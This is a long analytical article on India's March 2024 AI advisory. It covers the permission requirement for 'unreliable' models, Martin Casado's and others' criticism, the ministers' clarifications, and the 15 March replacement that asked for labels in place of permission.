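# Martin Casado's attack on India's March 2024 AI advisory

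## What India asked of AI companies on 1 March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India. Martin Casado, a general partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called this "a travesty" on X, and founders, other investors and lawyers also objected. MeitY said it had not meant the rule for startups, and on 15 March it replaced the notice, asking for labels instead of permission.

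The notice of 1 March (the "March 1 advisory") was a short letter to "intermediaries or platforms". Indian ministries normally use advisories to remind companies of their existing statutory duties. This one also contained a duty that lawyers could not find in any statute, and the dispute over it depends on how Indian law treats intermediaries.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

India had no law specific to AI in March 2024. MeitY relied on the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and the rules it had made under that Act in 2021 (the IT Rules). The IT Act defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record "on behalf of another person", or who provides a service with respect to that record (quoted in Amnesty International, 2026). Intermediaries include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes.

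Section 79 of the IT Act, listed in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's database of laws as *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* (2000), gives intermediaries a protection known as safe harbour. An intermediary that qualifies is not liable for information that third parties put on its service. To qualify, it must either only run the system that carries or stores the information, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, and choosing or altering its contents. It must also observe "due diligence" and any guidelines that the central government prescribes. It loses the protection if it helps with an unlawful act, or if it learns of unlawful material on its service and does not remove it quickly.

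The IT Rules spell out what due diligence means. Rule 3(1)(b), in the version of MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021) that applied in March 2024, requires an intermediary to tell its users about eleven kinds of forbidden content and to make "reasonable efforts" to keep them off its service. The list includes obscene material, content harmful to children, copyright infringement, misinformation, impersonation, viruses, threats to national security or public order, advertisements for unapproved online games and, as a catch-all, anything that breaks any other law. Three weeks before the advisory, deputy IT minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar told Parliament in a written answer, MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), that an intermediary that fails in its duties under the IT Rules loses safe harbour and can be prosecuted.

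Chatbots fit this scheme badly because safe harbour covers third-party information, and a chatbot composes its own answers. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, pointed out at the time that the IT Rules do not explicitly count AI models as intermediaries, but the Indian law firm PSA's *Analysis* (2024) treated ChatGPT as one. The government has never given a general answer. In July 2026 it told Parliament that the matter "depends upon the nature of the service provided", according to the news agency ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). So a company running a chatbot in 2024 could not be sure that safe harbour covered it in the first place.

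### From deepfakes to Gemini

MeitY turned to AI models through its work on deepfakes, the convincing fake audio, images and video that AI tools can produce. According to Amber Sinha's *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the ministry asked the largest social networks in November 2023 to take deepfakes down within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. A broader advisory to all intermediaries followed in December. The law firm JSA dates it to 23 December in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), but the ministry's answer to Parliament gives 26 December, which is almost certainly right.

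In the December advisory, MeitY told intermediaries to remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and to let victims report violations in the app. It also told them to remind users at every login what content Rule 3(1)(b) forbids. The IT Rules require intermediaries to tell users about their terms only once a year, so MeitY was already using advisories to ask for somewhat more than the rules required.

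In late February 2024 a journalist posted a screenshot on X of Google's chatbot, Gemini, answering a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to The Tribune's *AI tool's reply on PM has Google in trouble*, Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". To a similar question about Donald Trump, it only suggested a Google search. On 23 February Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the responses were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and of several provisions of the criminal code, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Not Always Reliable In Responding To Prompts*. The ministry planned to send Google a formal notice demanding an explanation.

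The legal accusation was weaker than it sounded. Chandrasekhar's post did not specify which of the eleven kinds of content Gemini had produced. Defamation was on the list by name until MeitY removed the word in October 2022. Misinformation is the most likely candidate, but the rule refers to information that is "patently false", and a statement that some experts have made an accusation is hard to call patently false if they did make it.

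Google did not dispute the point. On 24 February it said it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and conceded that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law," in a post reproduced in Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024). In the same exchange he added that Indian citizens were "NOT to be experimented on" with unreliable models. Within a week MeitY had turned Google's description of Gemini into a category, unreliable software, that needed the government's consent.

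India was also weeks away from a general election, which MeitY mentioned in the advisory. The Internet Governance Project saw the advisory as part of a wider increase in scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the vote. As evidence of uneven treatment, it cited Krutrim, an Indian chatbot released to the public that winter, which also gave answers full of errors and invented facts but drew far less attention than Gemini. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Krutrim's mistakes did not concern the prime minister's reputation and had not gone viral in the same way.

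### The clauses of the March 1 advisory

MeitY began the advisory by complaining that intermediaries and platforms were failing to do the due diligence required by the IT Rules. NDTV printed nearly all of the rest.

The first instruction, on unlawful content, told intermediaries and platforms to ensure that the AI models, software or algorithms on their services did not permit users to host, share or publish anything that Rule 3(1)(b) forbids. This resembled the rule itself, except that the rule requires reasonable efforts and MeitY was now asking for a result. A result is much harder to promise for a system that generates new text on demand.

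The advisory also asked companies to ensure that their services did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". PSA noted that the electoral part overlaps with the existing ban on misinformation. Bias in general is not among the eleven kinds of content. PSA also doubted that anyone could comply. For example, most Indian languages have gendered nouns, so a model may produce gendered output when a user expects neutral output. Some biases also appear only when people use a system in a particular setting.

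MeitY's third requirement was "explicit permission of the Government of India" for using "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, generative AI, software or algorithms, or for making them available to users on the "Indian Internet". News reports mostly described a duty to ask before launching a product. The wording is broader because it covers any use or availability and makes no exception for models that Indians were already using.

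In the same clause, MeitY told companies to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of such models' output before deploying them. It suggested a "consent popup" to tell users the same thing, but used the word "may" rather than the "must" it had used for permission. In a fourth instruction, MeitY told companies to warn users in their terms of service that dealing in unlawful information could lead to punishment or the loss of their accounts.

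A separate paragraph covered tools that let people create or alter text, audio or video that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. MeitY advised intermediaries offering such tools to label the output or embed "permanent unique metadata" in it. The metadata had to make it possible to tell that the content came from the intermediary's tools, or to identify the user or the intermediary. It also had to make it possible to identify the "creator or first originator" of the deepfake.

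Indian law already had a much narrower tracing duty. Under Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules, only the largest social media companies must be able to identify the first originator of a message, and only for matters such as national security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse material. The advisory extended the duty to any intermediary with a generative tool and to any output that might mislead. PSA thought the most plausible reading would cover large portions of what users generate with prompts, and expected compliance to be slow and expensive.

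MeitY warned that non-compliance "to the provisions of the IT Act and/or IT Rules" could lead to prosecution of intermediaries, platforms or users. Such breaches already carried penalties, and the warning set no penalty for ignoring the advisory itself. Finally, MeitY "requested" all intermediaries to comply immediately and to submit an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days.

### What the text left undefined

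Lawyers who tried to advise clients on the permission requirement struggled to interpret most of its terms. No Indian law or regulation defines "under-testing" or "unreliable", and Sinha added that the terms have no settled meaning in the scientific literature either. Developers keep testing and changing widely used models after release, and all of those models make mistakes. If fallibility is "inherent", as MeitY wrote in its own labelling clause, then every generative model is arguably unreliable and needed permission. The text also supports a narrower reading that confines the requirement to beta versions and experiments, which is roughly how ThePrint's *Govt clarifies on advisory asking companies to seek nod for AI platforms* described it.

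The term "platform" was also unclear. Neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules defines it, as the law firm Khaitan & Co observed in *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* (2024), yet MeitY listed it alongside "intermediary" as though it meant something more. An online shop that sells only its own stock is a platform in ordinary speech but not an intermediary in law. PSA guessed that MeitY had meant other kinds of intermediary, such as search engines and marketplaces, and argued that anyone else the ministry tried to regulate this way could challenge it in court. Chandrasekhar said on X that only large platforms had to ask for permission, but he gave no threshold for "large".

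The advisory also left "Indian Internet" undefined, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out. It could mean services hosted in India, services aimed at Indian users, or anything an Indian user can open in a browser. Whether the advisory covers a foreign developer that puts model weights online for anyone to download depends on which meaning applies.

The largest gap was procedural. MeitY required the permission of "the Government of India" without naming an office that would grant it. The text has no application form, list of required documents, time limit for a decision or route of appeal. India also had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show that its model was no longer "under-testing". PSA could only suggest that clients keep good records of their test results and data sources in case someone asked. In The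 Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information*, the advocates Ravi Singh Chhikara and Vaishali Chauhan worried that a government that can refuse a model for any reason could favour the ones that flatter it, which is a particular concern before an election.

### Whether the advisory bound anyone

An advisory is not a binding rule in Indian law, and JSA cited a long line of court judgments in support. The government agreed, at least when pressed. According to JSA, both Chandrasekhar and the senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, confirmed that compliance was voluntary.

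Later events support this reading. In March 2026 MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules that would make compliance with its advisories a condition of safe harbour, which it would hardly need if the advisories were already binding. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* reports that no rule had previously tied the two together, and that platforms could "contest or delay acting on advisories without consequence". In August 2026 an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring that provision into force separately (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

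MeitY may have lacked the power to impose the permission requirement even by a proper rule. Section 79 of the IT Act lets the central government prescribe guidelines for intermediaries, and section 87 lets it make rules, including the IT Rules. But these provisions concern the conditions on which an intermediary escapes liability for other people's content. PSA found nothing in the Act that empowers the government to license AI models, and called the requirement arguably an overreach. Chhikara and Chauhan went further and doubted that the Act authorized it at all. The validity of the IT Rules was also unsettled, since by Sinha's count 17 petitions challenging their constitutionality were before Indian courts that March.

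Chandrasekhar defended the process of permission, labelling and consent as an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". Sinha asked which legal provision allowed the government to offer such insurance. Section 79 contains no exemption for products that a ministry has approved, and nothing in the advisory would have stopped a user from suing over a model that had permission.

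Still, a cautious company had reasons to comply. Much of the advisory restated Rule 3, and PSA warned that a company ignoring those parts might breach its legal due diligence duties. It advised intermediaries of every size to heed the advisory until MeitY issued a formal clarification. For a company like Google, safe harbour protects its search and video services as well as anything it does with AI, so a dispute with the ministry over one chatbot put those services at risk too. Chandrasekhar had also told the Economic Times, in remarks that Asia Financial's *India Says Big Tech Needs Approval to Release Untested AI Tools* repeats, that although the advisory was not legally binding, it was "the future of regulation", and that companies which did not comply would at some point face a law.

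The advisory could also affect developers who did not meet the definition of an intermediary. PSA expected a search engine or social network that built its service on someone else's model to pass the burden to the model's developer by contract, demanding audits, warranties about testing, and indemnities against trouble the model caused. A small AI company selling to a large platform could therefore have to meet the terms of a notice that was not legally binding on the platform itself.

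## Casado's post, the wider backlash and the minister's reply

MeitY sent out the March 1 advisory on a Friday evening, and by Monday founders, investors and lawyers were attacking it on X. In April 2023 the government had told Parliament it was not considering a law on AI or any regulation of its growth, so the advisory "jolted the industry", as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, put it. Ten days before the advisory, Chandrasekhar had said a first draft of AI regulations would appear in June or July.

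### Casado and his post

Martin Casado is a computer scientist by training whose doctoral research at Stanford helped found software-defined networking, in which central software, rather than each switch, controls how traffic moves through a network. He co-founded Nicira, a networking company that VMware bought in 2012. He also helped create a Stanford course on cybersecurity policy and taught it with William Perry, a former US defence secretary. He later joined Andreessen Horowitz (often written a16z), where he leads the team that invests in software infrastructure, including AI.

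The firm has a large financial interest in how governments treat AI. Dotan (2026), in *A16z's Martin Casado*, reports that Casado's team had backed both the coding tool Cursor and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models. Buyers acquired both companies within four days of each other in 2026, and OpenRouter alone returned more than 50 times the firm's investment in two years. Those gains came after the dispute with India, but in 2024 Casado was already working with private companies that planned to spend $100 million or more on training a model. He acknowledged his interest that December, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*).

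Searches did not find the original post, so its wording here comes from news reports, which quote different parts. The Indian news site The Wire quotes the opening, with an expletive partly masked: "Good fu****g lord. What a travesty." CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, leaves out the expletive but quotes more of what followed. Casado objected to "requiring government approval to deploy a model", called it "anti innovation" and "anti public", and added "we all lose". Neither outlet dates the post, but Casado wrote it between the evening of Friday 1 March and Monday 4 March, when The Wire quoted it.

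In the quoted words, Casado objects to approval as such and claims that it slows innovation and harms the public, without giving an argument for any of this. He and his colleagues argued these points at length elsewhere, but almost always about American proposals, so applying their reasoning to India is an inference.

### Why Casado opposed approval

Casado had addressed licensing directly three months earlier, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum on AI risk. He warned that calls for AI licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" to sideline startups. A permission requirement is a form of licensing, so this is probably the closest guide to what he meant in March.

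Casado set out a more general test later in 2024, while campaigning against California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to report on their safety measures, and exposed them to liability if they neglected good practice and a catastrophe followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an August interview with his colleague Sriram Krishnan, Casado said that any new regulation of software should fit existing software law and respond to a "marginal risk", meaning a danger that AI adds to what people can already do with ordinary networked software.

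His example of a technology that passed the test was the early internet. The Morris worm, a self-copying program, had knocked out real computers, and relying on networks left a country more exposed in a conflict. Casado thought nobody had shown anything comparable for AI. Casado (2024) added in a December op-ed, *a16z partner Martin Casado*, that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats.

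India's permission requirement would meet neither condition. PSA found no power in the IT Act to license AI models, and a chatbot's answer about a politician, which any website could have published, prompted the advisory.

The test has an obvious weakness, however, because it makes regulators wait for evidence of a new kind of harm when the first instance could be very bad. Krishnan put a version of this objection to Casado, asking why anyone should mind rules aimed only at future catastrophes and the largest developers. Casado replied that such rules do immediate harm, because companies like Meta would stop releasing open models (models that anyone can download and run) if they could not tell what liability they faced. He also argued that models were becoming no more dangerous and that their progress seemed to be slowing. Progress since then has counted against the second claim, and an argument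 based on the absence of evidence in 2024 has to be made again as models improve.

Casado and his firm based their innovation argument mainly on regulatory capture. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) describe how established companies seek laws that protect their position and that newcomers cannot afford to satisfy, and they call bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. Anjney Midha, another investor at the firm, applied the idea to SB 1047 in an interview published by a16z, calling the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation". Large companies, unlike small ones, have lawyers and lobbyists who can shape the definitions. The same reasoning applies to India, where Google can wait months for a ministry to answer a letter but a startup that changes its model every week cannot.

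Casado's reasons for calling the approval requirement "anti public" are harder to reconstruct. In the Senate statement, he argued that open models are safer for the public because many outsiders can inspect them for flaws, and that they prevent a few corporations from controlling what people learn. He mentioned "corporate or state revisions of history" as one danger of concentration, a relevant concern in India, where the government had just objected to a description of its prime minister. In the op-ed, he argued that the public loses whenever regulation delays useful AI, such as systems for driving or medical diagnosis.

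The safety part of this argument was weak. Programmers can read open source code line by line, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Casado wrongly asserted that recent advances had "solved" this problem. Researchers at the time could explain only fragments of what large models did.

Casado was open to some AI regulation. He told Krishnan he would start with particular applications, and named deepfakes, child abuse material and privacy. The March 1 advisory's clause on labelling deepfakes was closer to this approach than its permission requirement, although Casado never endorsed the clause. By December he was dismissing fears that deepfakes would swing the US election as "fear-mongering".

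### What the other critics argued

Founders mostly objected to the cost and delay. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory "a bad move by India", though neither The Wire nor CoinGeek quotes a reason. Pratik Desai had worked full-time on AI for Indian farming for four years, and his startup, Kisan AI, was training a cheap model to recognise crop pests and diseases. He called the news "terrible and demotivating".

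Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the American company Abacus.AI, predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through". She pointed out that a company would need approval even to deploy an open model with seven billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. She also expected the paperwork to strengthen India's existing monopolies, which is close to Casado's argument about capture. Several startups made the same complaint, and Sinha quoted them as saying that the advisory "only allows giant corporations who can afford additional resources" to compete.

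A small company normally releases an imperfect product and improves it as users complain. ProductGeeks' *India's BrainDrain 2.0 begins* argued that under the permission requirement, it would need a nearly finished product before it had any users. The article also doubted that anyone in government knew enough to approve a model. A startup in Dubai or Stockholm would find it easier to block Indian visitors than to apply for permission. If so, Indians would lose access to foreign tools even if the government never refused an application.

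The columnist Mihir Sharma argued similarly that India's outsourcing companies would compete badly if foreign rivals had free AI tools and they did not. Sharma cited earlier cases of overregulation as evidence that the fear was reasonable. India banned drones or restricted them heavily until 2021, and in 2008 the central bank limited mobile payments to registered banks. These cases show that Indian regulators had been heavy-handed before, but they are weaker evidence of lasting damage, since Sharma also describes India's financial technology sector as booming.

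The lawyers were more concerned with who was exercising the power and on what authority. Apar Gupta, a lawyer who works on digital rights, asked on 4 March which statute the ministry had used. During the earlier dispute over Gemini, he had questioned whether a minister should control website blocking and internet censorship, given that ministers have political interests. He suggested that an autonomous body outside the ministry might do this better. Chandrasekhar was by then a candidate for the ruling party in the coming election, which made the conflict of interest hard to dismiss.

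Meghna Bal, director of the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank, addressed the legal question in an article ThePrint published on 6 March. According to the summary in ThePrint's *2024 MeitY Advisory*, the advisory went "well beyond the scope of the IT rules" because it seemed to create a mandate to govern AI.

Like Casado, these critics opposed the advisory, but different changes would have satisfied them. An act of Parliament that clearly authorised the permission requirement would have answered Bal's objection. Gupta would have worried less about political control if an independent regulator had made the decisions. Many founders could have accepted an exemption for small companies, or perhaps a quick and predictable procedure. Casado would probably have rejected all of these, because even a lawful, independent and efficient licensing office would require developers to get the government's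 approval, and under his test only a new danger could justify that requirement.

### Chandrasekhar's clarification

Chandrasekhar did not at first describe the advisory as narrow. When he announced it over the weekend, he said India was moving to a regime in which "a lot of rigour is needed before a product is launched", and compared AI with cars and microprocessors, which companies do not release straight from the laboratory. The comparison is a better argument for testing AI products than for requiring government permission to launch them. India requires official certification for new car models, but chipmakers mostly rely on their own tests.

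On Monday 4 March, the minister narrowed the advisory's scope. He wrote on X that it was for "significant platforms" and that asking MeitY for permission "is only for large platforms and will not apply to startups", as quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Advisory Applicable on Big Platforms, Not on Start-Ups*. He added that the advisory targeted "untested AI platforms". The same post contained his remark about an "insurance policy" for platforms.

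In a second post that day, Chandrasekhar argued that platforms already face consequences under India's IT and criminal laws if they enable or directly produce unlawful content. He said they could protect themselves by labelling their systems, obtaining users' consent and, if they were major platforms, getting permission "before u deploy error prone platforms". He blamed the "noise and confusion" on people who should have known better. He also wrote that India's ambitions in AI and the safety of its internet users "are not binaries".

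The senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a narrower account on the same day. He said the advisory concerned AI on social media and not in agriculture or healthcare, according to *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), understood him to mean "significant social media intermediaries", a category that the IT Rules define by number of users. That term would have been much clearer than "large platforms". But a strict reading might exclude Gemini, the chatbot that had started the dispute, because Gemini is not a social network, even if its owner also runs one.

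Some commentators defended the government's aims. Sharma thought its concern about the election was legitimate, since India had about 900 million potential voters and officials suspected American platforms of doing little to fight misinformation. An essay from CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, called the March 1 advisory "timely" for its attempt to contain premature releases, biased algorithms and viral deepfakes, but criticised its lack of clear legal backing. The essay suggested that, until India had better institutions, platforms should report the results of their own internal tests and let independent experts evaluate them, which would allow some outside scrutiny of new models without giving a ministry a veto.

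### Which objections the reply met

The clarification was a real concession to small Indian startups. Desai could take comfort from both ministers' statements, since Kisan AI was a startup and worked in agriculture. Reddy's example of a small open model also became much less persuasive, at least where a startup was deploying the model.

However, the concession was not secure, because neither minister changed the text, which still addressed all intermediaries and platforms. AZB & Partners noted that the IT Act and the IT Rules define neither "startup" nor "large platform", and that some startups have a great many users. Perplexity was a startup with a product used around the world, so Srinivas could not be sure whether the advisory applied to his company. Sinha also found it odd that, if permission protected companies from lawsuits, the government would deny that protection to the startups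 least able to afford one.

Exempting startups reduced the paperwork but did not help companies that relied on large platforms for AI. Most startups build on models trained by others, often Google, Meta or OpenAI, and would suffer if India delayed or refused those models. The outsourcing companies that Sharma worried about were in the same position. Casado made this argument against SB 1047, which also exempted cheaper models.

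The reply did even less to answer the lawyers' objections. Chandrasekhar did not name a statute that allowed the ministry to demand permission. His talk of insurance raised another objection from the lawyer Mishi Choudhary, who told him on X that the government has no role in a private lawsuit between a user and a company, so it cannot insure either of them. The focus on large platforms did not ease the worry about censorship either, because most people would ask chatbots political questions on those platforms, and a government that wanted to influence the answers would start there.

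### Whether Casado described the advisory fairly

Casado's phrase, "requiring government approval to deploy a model", omits two limits in the advisory. MeitY addressed intermediaries and platforms, not every developer, and it asked for permission only for "under-testing / unreliable" models. The second omission matters less because no one could have said which models were reliable. Casado also understated the clause's scope, since it covered any use of such a model as well as its release.

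The word "requiring" is easier to dispute. Both ministers said compliance was voluntary, and no statute made the clause enforceable, yet someone who read only Casado's post would have thought India had passed a binding licensing rule. The phrase was wrong about Indian law, but it was a fair short description of what MeitY had written. The ministry's letter used the word "must", demanded immediate compliance and mentioned prosecution, and Casado may well have posted before either minister explained that it was only advice. By Monday evening the phrase was out of date on startups, but it remained accurate for large platforms, which Chandrasekhar was still advising to get permission before they deployed.

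## The replacement advisory of 15 March 2024

MeitY issued a replacement (the "March 15 advisory") on the evening of Friday 15 March, the day before companies' status reports were due. It cancelled the March 1 advisory in full. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) notes that the December 2023 advisory on deepfakes remained in force, so companies still had older requests, such as the login reminders, to deal with.

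### What changed between the two texts

MeitY reused much of the original advisory's language in the replacement. The table compares the original, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), with press quotations and law firm summaries of the replacement.

| Subject | March 1 advisory | March 15 advisory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Explicit permission" for "under-testing / unreliable" models | No permission needed | Removed |
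| Status report | Due within 15 days | None | Removed |
| Originator of a deepfake | Label or metadata must help identify the "creator or first originator" | Apparently no such duty, though summaries differ | Probably removed |
| Users who alter content | No separate provision | Metadata should identify the user or computer that made the change | Added |
| Warning label on models | Needed before deployment on the "Indian Internet" | Needed before release to "users in India" | Reworded |
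| Pop-up | "Consent popup" suggested | "Consent popup" or an equivalent suggested | Reworded |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | The same, plus content that breaks any other law | Reworded |
| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or threaten the electoral process | Same | Kept |
| Terms of service | Must warn users about the consequences of unlawful content | Same | Kept |
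| Possible deepfakes | Label or permanent metadata showing which service made them | Same | Kept |
| Timing | Immediate compliance | Same | Kept |
| Penalties | Possible prosecution for breaking the IT Act or IT Rules | Same in substance | Kept |

MeitY removed the permission requirement from the clause on unreliable models and also changed the clause's scope. Under the new wording, reproduced in Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*, such models "should be made available to users in India only after appropriately labelling" their possible unreliability. "Users in India" is easier to apply than the earlier "Indian Internet" because it does not depend on where the servers are. The old clause also covered any use of an unreliable model, so a company testing one internally arguably needed permission, whereas the new clause covers only release to users. But MeitY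 added the words "or further development on such models", which extend the clause to a startup that adapts someone else's open model.

MeitY still did not define "unreliable", but this mattered much less than before, because a company that guessed wrong now risked leaving out a label rather than failing to get government approval. The Indian law blog IPRMENTLAW doubted that any AI company could guarantee its system's accuracy, which would mean that every model needed a label. PSA thought a minimal disclaimer would be enough. IPRMENTLAW was less sure whether the small notice near ChatGPT's input box counted as an "equivalent mechanism" to a pop-up.

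Some of the apparent tightening made little difference. Rule 3(1)(b) already banned content that violates any law in force, although AZB & Partners called the extension to all other laws "expansive to say the least". The March 1 advisory had already threatened prosecution under other criminal laws, which IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* describes as an expansion of the penalties in the replacement.

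MeitY most likely dropped the duty to identify a deepfake's first originator, though summaries of the advisory conflict. JSA says the duty survived and that MeitY extended it to anyone who later changed the content. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* also lists the originator, in language very close to the March 1 text. But the clause as quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content*, with some words omitted from the middle, requires a label showing that the content came from the intermediary's service and metadata identifying a user who makes changes. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan lists the change from identifying the originator to identifying a later editor among the main differences between the two advisories, and AZB's summary does not mention an originator.

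The new duty may be just as hard to meet. If someone downloads a labelled video and edits it on a laptop with unrelated software, the service that made the video cannot record who edited it. CeRAI noted in its essay that tracing a deepfake's creator is not always feasible, especially outside the platform.

The clause on bias and elections, the one closest to the government's complaint about Gemini, did not change. IT secretary S. Krishnan had said the ministry acted mainly because AI tools gave different results depending on where people used them, which could become a serious concern before the election. The election had not yet taken place on 15 March, so MeitY still had a reason to keep the clause. IPRMENTLAW asked whether a true statement about a political leader could count as a threat to the electoral process, and the new text left this unclear.

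### A startup and Google under each version

Under the March 1 text, a startup offering Indian users a chatbot built on a small open model, like the one in Bindu Reddy's example, probably needed permission. The text made no exception for small companies or small models, and on the broad reading every generative model is unreliable. If the clause covered only beta versions and experiments, a startup with a finished product could have gone ahead without permission. Google's case was clearer because the company had conceded that Gemini was not always reliable, and the clause applied to models already on the market.

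After Chandrasekhar's social media posts of 4 March, a company no longer needed permission if it was a startup. Even then its position was insecure, because a minister's posts are not legal instruments, as *A Tale of Two Advisories*, on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, pointed out.

Google was still supposed to ask for permission for Gemini under the March 1 advisory. Vaishnaw's statement that the advisory concerned social media left some doubt about whether it covered Gemini, but the ministry's list of recipients removes most of it. According to datenschutz notizen, MeitY sent the advisory to eight large services, and the entry for Google reads "Google/YouTube (for Gemini)".

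Under the March 15 text, neither Google nor the startup needs permission, but Google should label Gemini. It is less certain whether the startup should label its chatbot. Chandrasekhar's exemption had concerned permission, not labels, and AZB noted that MeitY did not write either minister's clarification into the new advisory. JSA reads the new text as covering all intermediaries and platforms. The startup would be sensible to add the label, since it costs almost nothing.

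However, a label would not have settled the original dispute with Google. Chandrasekhar had said in February that being unreliable did not exempt a company from the law, and the clause on unlawful content also applies to labelled models. If Gemini gave the same answer about Modi under a warning, the ministry could make the same accusation.

### Did permission survive for eight platforms?

*AI In The Spotlight* (2024), published on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, contradicts this reading. It states that the March 15 advisory kept the permission requirement for eight platforms: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat. A second Mondaq article repeated the claim a month later in very similar words.

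The claim is wrong. The clause that Inc42 quotes makes a label the only condition for releasing an unreliable model and has no separate rule for large platforms. AZB, JSA, PSA and Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan all report that MeitY removed the permission requirement, and none mentions an exception.

The mistake probably came from the list of recipients. Inc42 reports that MeitY sent the new letter to eight services, the same eight that Mondaq names. Chandrasekhar had also said on 4 March that only large platforms needed permission, and a reader could easily have merged the two facts. But if all eight recipients still needed permission, the new letter would not have lifted the requirement for any company that received it.

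The advisory addresses every intermediary and platform, but the ministry did not send it to Adobe or to the Indian AI companies Sarvam AI and Krutrim. The Internet Governance Project had cited Krutrim's chatbot as evidence of uneven treatment. Krutrim's absence from the list of recipients is consistent with that suspicion, but also with Vaishnaw's simpler explanation that the ministry was concerned with large social media companies.

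### How critics received the replacement

Lawyers mostly welcomed the end of the permission requirement. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan called the new approach realistic, and IAPP thought the ministry had balanced safety and innovation fairly. Apar Gupta, who had asked which statute authorized the first advisory, thought the replacement kept most of that advisory's faults.

Much of the text supports Gupta. JSA found the legal basis as unclear as before, and MeitY had not specified what kind of label it would accept. AZB was unsure whether a platform with no AI tools of its own had to police AI content that its users had made elsewhere. The letter still combined advice with demands. The law firm Saraf and Partners concluded from the letter's language and officials' comments that the government expected companies to treat it as compulsory, even if no court would enforce it.

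CeRAI accepted that MeitY had settled the most contentious issue. It also approved of warning users that they could lose their accounts over unlawful content, a step that is easy to take and might slow the spread of deepfakes. Its main complaint was about procedure. It described the episode as an "unfortunate back and forth" and called for a more consultative and long-term approach, with updated laws and a framework that coordinates several agencies. It thought compliance on bias, for example, was nearly impossible without technical guidance, test datasets or safety benchmarks. Consultation might well have revealed this problem before MeitY issued either advisory.

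In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Karthik Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, drew a more favourable lesson. He wrote that the quick withdrawal "testifies to the nimbleness and agility" of the government's approach, and predicted that OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft would now bring more untested models to India. Two weeks is fast for a ministry to abandon a policy, but the speed helped mainly because the first letter was so flawed, and Nachiappan also wrote that the government's clarifications "muddied the waters further". The essay is more convincing on the policy that followed, which let companies release models while keeping "the hammer" nearby in case they spread misinformation.

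### Why MeitY dropped the permission requirement

The passages the press quoted from the March 15 advisory give no reason for the change. Most outside accounts attribute it to the backlash. CeRAI cites "scathing criticism from startups and investors", and Saraf and Partners say the backlash forced the government to act. AZB more cautiously says the change was "presumably due to industry concerns". None names an official who confirmed this.

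The timing supports them, since Chandrasekhar exempted startups after one weekend of criticism, and the two requirements MeitY removed outright, permission and the status report, involved the most paperwork. But pressure from founders does not fully explain the 15 March replacement. Founders had already won their exemption on 4 March, at least on the minister's word, so the companies that gained most directly from the replacement were Google, Meta and the other large recipients. Startups that relied on those companies' models also gained. Nachiappan mentions sharp objections from foreign technology firms, which may have mattered more at this stage, but does not describe any lobbying.

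Legal weakness is a plausible second cause. JSA presents the new advisory as a response to ambiguities in the old one, and the permission requirement had the least support in the IT Act of any clause. The requirement was also unworkable without a procedure for applying. But if legal doubts drove the decision, MeitY acted on them very selectively, because it kept its demands on bias and metadata, which also went beyond the rules, and again cited no specific power to make them.

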